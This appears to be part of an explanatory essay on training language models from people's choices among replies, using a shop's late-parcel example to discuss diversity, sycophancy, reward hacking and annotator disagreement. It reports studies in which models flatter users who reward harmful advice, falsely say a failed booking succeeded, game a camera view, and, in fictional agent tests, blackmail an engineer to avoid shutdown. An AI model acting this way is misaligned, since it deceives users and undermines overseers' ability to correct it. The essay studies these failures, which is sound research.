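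*Verbalized Sampling* suggests asking the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting. Asking for the probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that requesting many answers worked about as well. Either prompt could give the trainer a more varied list. But the replies answer a different request from the customer's, so the developer should check how likely the model is to give each one in response to the customer's original message.

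### Preferring good replies that are rare

A developer can also select training pairs to counter the loss of variety. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of replies, score them with a reward model, and train on pairs from the pool using the DPO loss. In one version of the method, the preferred output is the least likely reply among those that score well, and the rejected output is the most likely among those that score badly. A threshold sets how far a reply may fall below the best score and still count as good. With a threshold of half the score range, the method prefers C to A in the parcel example, the same pair the trainer's click produces.

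The researchers tested the method by having a model invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original Llama model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Across 10,000 outputs, an average of 24% of its valid entries were distinct values. That share fell to 9% after DPO on fresh samples and rose to 54% with the new method, with similar quality scores. When the task was to list keywords for stories, the new method's lists were 75% more diverse than those produced after DPO, but their quality was 6% lower.

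These are creative tasks, where variety is valuable in itself. A shop, by contrast, may be happy to send every customer the same good reply. If it wants variety, trainers could mark every acceptable reply instead of only the best, and the developer could then prefer the rarest.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

Researchers disagree about whether a model can gain new abilities from training on its own samples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both were given enough attempts. On one benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained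 version did.

In a test on competition mathematics, nearly all the problems the trained model solved were ones the base model could also solve. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success, since researchers who read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at any number of attempts. On this evidence, training on a model's own samples makes its existing abilities more reliable, but new abilities have to come from another source.

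*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position. A curriculum presents training problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. To see why this could work, suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3. It completes the proof about six times in a million, so 1,024 attempts would include a complete proof only 0.6% of the time. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. It can learn this entirely from its own samples, even if none of them contains the whole proof.

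Some results also go against the pattern that Yue and colleagues describe. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained mainly on its mistakes solved more AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts than the untrained model did, though only three more. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 solutions per problem during training, instead of 8, slightly improved results when the model had many attempts. They left open whether much more training would eventually overtake the base model, so their findings apply to the training methods of early 2025 and do not establish a permanent limit.

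Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A softmax gives every output some probability, so no answer is impossible. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within the base model's reach if the model solves it within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. Huo and colleagues count training as exploration if it raises the probability of correct solutions that the base model is unlikely to produce. A solution with probability 0.0001 has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. If training raised the solution's probability to 0.5, most users would call it a new ability.

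Alternative-choice feedback is much more limited, because a trainer who reads five replies sees very little of what the model could produce in 256 attempts.

### When someone has to write the answer

Sampling cannot supply facts that are missing from both the model and the customer's message, such as a parcel's delivery date. If the parcel will arrive on Thursday, a long enough list of guesses will include Thursday, but a trainer who picks that reply rewards the model for guessing. The developer should instead connect the model to the tracking system or train it on a reply that offers to check.

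If a likely reply is sound except for one detail, such as an outdated refund period, the trainer can correct that detail and keep the rest of the model's wording. If no reply takes the right approach, someone has to write one. The number of failed samples is a rough guide to when to stop looking. If 5% of a model's answers were acceptable, 60 samples in a row would all be bad only about 5% of the time, so after such a run the share of acceptable answers is probably below 5%.

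Once the developer has a written answer, pairing it with the model's current output adds little. Pan and colleagues proved that DPO with fixed preferred answers and fresh rejected ones from the model is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, with a mild KL penalty. In their tests, the two methods reached win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% on one dataset and 19.0% and 18.7% on another.

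Training a model to prefer the written answer over another excellent one can make the model worse. Geng and colleagues found that this happened to the Tülu model when they trained it to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over answers from models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. Both answers in each pair became less likely, and the researchers suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour. Fine-tuning on the manager's reply avoids this risk. If the model then offers a replacement 10% of the time, at least one of five samples will include the offer 41% of the time, and the trainer can go back to choosing among the model's own samples.

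## What human choices fail to capture

The trainer may pick a worse reply even when a good one is on the list, either because the worse reply is more flattering or because the trainer has no way to spot its mistake. Trainers also disagree with one another, and a model that learns the right reply to a message about a late parcel may behave no better in other situations.

### The update that users liked

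On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear even when this was bad for them. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much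 on short-term feedback. It did not report training a version without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

Replacing thumbs with choices between replies might not solve the problem. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before release. In tests of this kind, it looks at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as well as thumbs, and the results suggested that users liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers warned that the model felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. So who gives the feedback may matter more than whether they press a thumb or pick from a list. A customer who is furious with the courier might well pick reply A, which blames the courier, over C, which explains how to trace the parcel, while a trainer employed by the shop has less reason to choose A.

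### Agreement in comparison data

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues thought it unclear how far RLHF caused sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues have since provided better evidence on whether the preference data itself rewards agreement, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to score replies in three public datasets of human choices by how strongly each agreed with the user, from 0 for a firm challenge to 6 for an explicit endorsement. They counted how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one.

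| Dataset | Who chose | Replies shown | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 2 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 2 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 4 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

In the remaining cases, the two replies were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, since people often favoured the more agreeable reply when the user was right. The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. For false claims about moral or personal matters, people preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but slightly preferred the less agreeable reply in Community Alignment.

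Community Alignment is the closest of the three to alternative-choice feedback, because its annotators picked from four replies, and they showed the weakest preference for agreement. But they came from a different population and had a different task, so the number of replies may not explain the weaker preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to the annotators' roles and instructions.

A weak preference can still have a large effect on the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of labeller bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. Suppose people choose a reply that agrees with a customer's mistake over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement then gets 0.2 more reward, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies its odds by 7.4. A model that agreed with the mistake 20% of the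 time before training would agree 65% of the time afterwards. The effect is the same whether the original preference came from pairs or from lists.

The paper's remedy is to choose the policy closest in KL divergence to the usual RLHF solution from among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. In this example, agreement would return to 20%, while the relative odds of any two replies that correct the mistake would stay the same as after RLHF training. The developer still needs a way to recognise when the customer is mistaken.

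### Learning whom to flatter

A model can also learn to flatter only the people who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in repeated rounds of KTO. In one setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, encouraged them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored about the same as the original.

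In another setting, the chatbot gave replies much like reply B, the unfounded promise. Users asked it to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool's output, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the setting with harmful temptations, mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training examples.

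Williams and colleagues attribute these results to imperfect feedback rather than to KTO. In preliminary experiments, they found similar behaviour with a variant of expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its best-rated samples. Fine-tuning on the reply a customer clicks is very similar, so a shop would probably not avoid the problem by having customers choose between replies instead of rating them thumbs up or down.

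The experiments show what training can do with such feedback, but they don't measure how many real users give it. Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would reward harmful advice. The researchers argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users behave this way.

They also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. In the parcel example, the model's input includes the customer's message but nothing about the trainer who later opens the list. The model could still learn habits that sway most trainers, such as sounding confident.

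### Mistakes the trainer cannot see

Suppose reply B promises delivery tomorrow, and the trainer, who has no access to the tracking system, cannot tell that the model made this up. Feedback from a trainer who has no opinion about the promise carries no information about it, but a trainer who believes it does more damage, because training then favours whatever made the promise believable. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Some of its samples admit a problem and others conceal it, and if trainers approve more often of those that conceal it, training makes concealment more likely. As the model gets better at producing convincing replies, its trainers' approval increasingly measures how convincing a reply is instead of how good it is.

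Even careful trainers can misjudge what a model has done. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In a robotics case, annotators watched a simulated hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera, which looked to them like grasping.

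Choosing the wrong alternative does more harm than failing to choose one. If the trainer believes the promise and records that B is better than A, an update of the same size as in the earlier table raises B's probability to 0.56, compared with 0.28 after a thumbs-down on A. The average reward falls to 0.57 instead of 0.89.

Comparing the listed replies can also expose some mistakes. If one reply promises delivery on Tuesday and another on Thursday, the trainer can see that the model is guessing. This works only when the replies contradict one another. If the model has learned an outdated refund period, every reply may repeat it.

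The usual solution is to help trainers judge the replies. The shop could show the tracking record next to them, or have a second model check each factual claim and flag the doubtful ones. Training on these better-informed judgements would favour fewer of the errors that people miss unaided. Delayed feedback would also help, because the shop knows by the next evening whether the parcel came.

How much an assistant helps trainers depends on what it can detect. When Williams and colleagues used language models to screen conversations, the models caught open encouragement of harmful behaviour more reliably than subtle steering. This result supports testing the assistant on subtle errors in particular, but it doesn't justify leaving trainers without one.

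Reading the model's written reasoning is another way to check a reply, but it may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team therefore wants better tools for monitoring a model's internal activity. A trainer choosing among five finished replies can't see how the model arrived at them.

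### Pushing a flawed measure too far

Any reward learned from people's choices only approximates what they want. Training that pushes hard enough on the approximation eventually produces outputs that score well without being what people want, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Casper and colleagues classify this problem as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF can remove it. The KL penalty only limits it. Leaving out the reward model doesn't remove it either, since the model trained with DPO still filled its answers with headings.

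If a trainer picks from a short list, each round can move the policy only so far. Rank every output from worst to best and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be an output's position in that ranking. The best of $n$ random samples then has probability density $n u^{n-1}$, where a single sample has density 1. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

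Choosing the best of four replies changes the model's distribution by 0.64 nats, or by at most that much if the model has a limited number of distinct replies. Training on one round of choices therefore cannot take the model far from text that people have already seen and judged, provided that training reproduces the trainers' picks without exaggerating them. DPO can exaggerate them when $\beta$ is small.

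The limit applies only to a single round. If the trainer's taste stays the same, two rounds of picking the best of four have the same effect as picking the best of 16 once, a change of up to 1.8 nats. Five rounds have the same effect as picking the best of 1,024, a change of up to 5.9 nats. If the trainer wrongly thinks B is the best reply, the process that took C to 93% in two rounds will take B to 97%.

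Unlike a fixed reward model, people can change their minds. If replies become absurdly apologetic, a trainer who reads the new samples will probably notice and start choosing plainer ones, whereas a reward model trained on earlier choices will keep giving the apologies high scores. Collecting new choices as the model changes should therefore ease over-optimisation, but only if trainers notice a flaw while some replies on the list still lack it.

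Since 2023, researchers have also studied language models as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they wrote grading instructions that emphasised it and others that played it down, then used them to train a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. An automated judge can assess more replies than a person can, but its instructions can introduce a preference for agreement that no human labeller expressed.

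### Several trainers and one model

So far we have assumed a single trainer with one ranking, but in practice many people supply the choices, and they often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which agreement among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. Standard methods treat the disagreement as noise around a single true reward, although some of it reflects differences in what people want.

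Suppose 60% of trainers prefer a warm apology and 40% prefer brief instructions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the apology's reward is then 0.41 higher. If the two replies start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the ideal policy produces the apology 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, and the minority almost never gets the reply it prefers.

Choosing from a list can distort the result further by splitting votes. Suppose 60% of trainers want an explanation of tracing and 40% want the refund policy. If the list contains two explanations of tracing and the first group divides evenly between them, each explanation gets 30% of the clicks and the refund policy wins with 40%, although either explanation would have beaten it by 60% to 40% in a direct comparison. Comparing replies in pairs or ranking them all works better here than picking a single favourite. Grouping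 near-duplicates helps if the two explanations are variations on the same reply, but not if they recommend different ways to trace the parcel.

A choice also leaves out how strongly people feel. Casper and colleagues give an example in which one kind of action is always worth 1 to an evaluator, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and appears worthless in the rest. The first wins 60% of comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average. In the parcel example, a promise of delivery tomorrow might please nine customers slightly and cost the tenth customer a day's wages, so it could win nine comparisons out of ten and still be the worse policy. A thumbs-down from the tenth customer would not record the size of the loss either. To learn that, the shop would have to ask how much better or worse the reply was, or look at complaints.

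Developers have tried to make their annotators more representative, and Community Alignment is one result. A more ambitious solution is to stop averaging people's preferences and let the model adapt to each user. But personalisation can bring sycophancy back. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased such agreement, even when the conversation came from a different person, while a long neutral text slightly reduced it. Williams and colleagues' model had likewise adapted to its users, which harmed the 2% who rewarded bad advice. A customer's profile can reasonably determine whether a reply is warm or brief, but it should not affect what the reply says about the delivery date.

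### Lessons that stay where the model learned them

Even correct and unanimous choices may change the model only in situations like those the trainers saw. Preference training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted mostly of chats. The models behaved well in chats, but in tests where they worked as agents, using software tools to pursue a goal, they sometimes did serious harm. In fictional scenarios, for example, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

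Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first had a model respond to thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. On three tests of this kind, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because those scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations.

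The researchers then added instructions to the prompt, such as a reminder to act openly and respect established rules, and removed them before training. The model behaved well in both sets of responses, but in the new set it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. This is discouraging for plain selection from a model's own samples, because training on the best ordinary responses was far less effective than training on responses the model could write with a little guidance. But the model still wrote the guided responses itself, so a developer could include responses generated this way in the trainer's list.

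Training on scenarios like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests, but not in separate, broader audits. Training carried over better when it used chats in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, with no tools and no temptation for the model itself. Three million tokens of these chats improved test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in a broad audit. When the researchers kept the draft responses instead of having Claude rewrite each one to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, the misbehaviour rate was 19% rather than about 1%.

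Lindsey is less optimistic about alignment training as a whole, writing that it often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Results on training with documents are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, improved behaviour and that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers used other documents, about aligned or misaligned AI, partway through training. The choice of documents made no substantial difference on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

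Narrow learning is not inevitable, at least for problems that someone can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

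A click teaches a general lesson poorly because it doesn't record the trainer's reason. The model could learn from "C beats A" to be honest about what it doesn't know, to avoid criticising couriers, or just to mention tracing when a parcel is late. Choices on lost refunds, cancelled orders and damaged goods would help separate these explanations, since only some of them predict the trainer's preference in every case. The trainer could also add a sentence explaining why C is better, which the developer could use to write further examples. To find out which lesson the model learned, the shop would have to test it on a kind of request that the trainers never saw.
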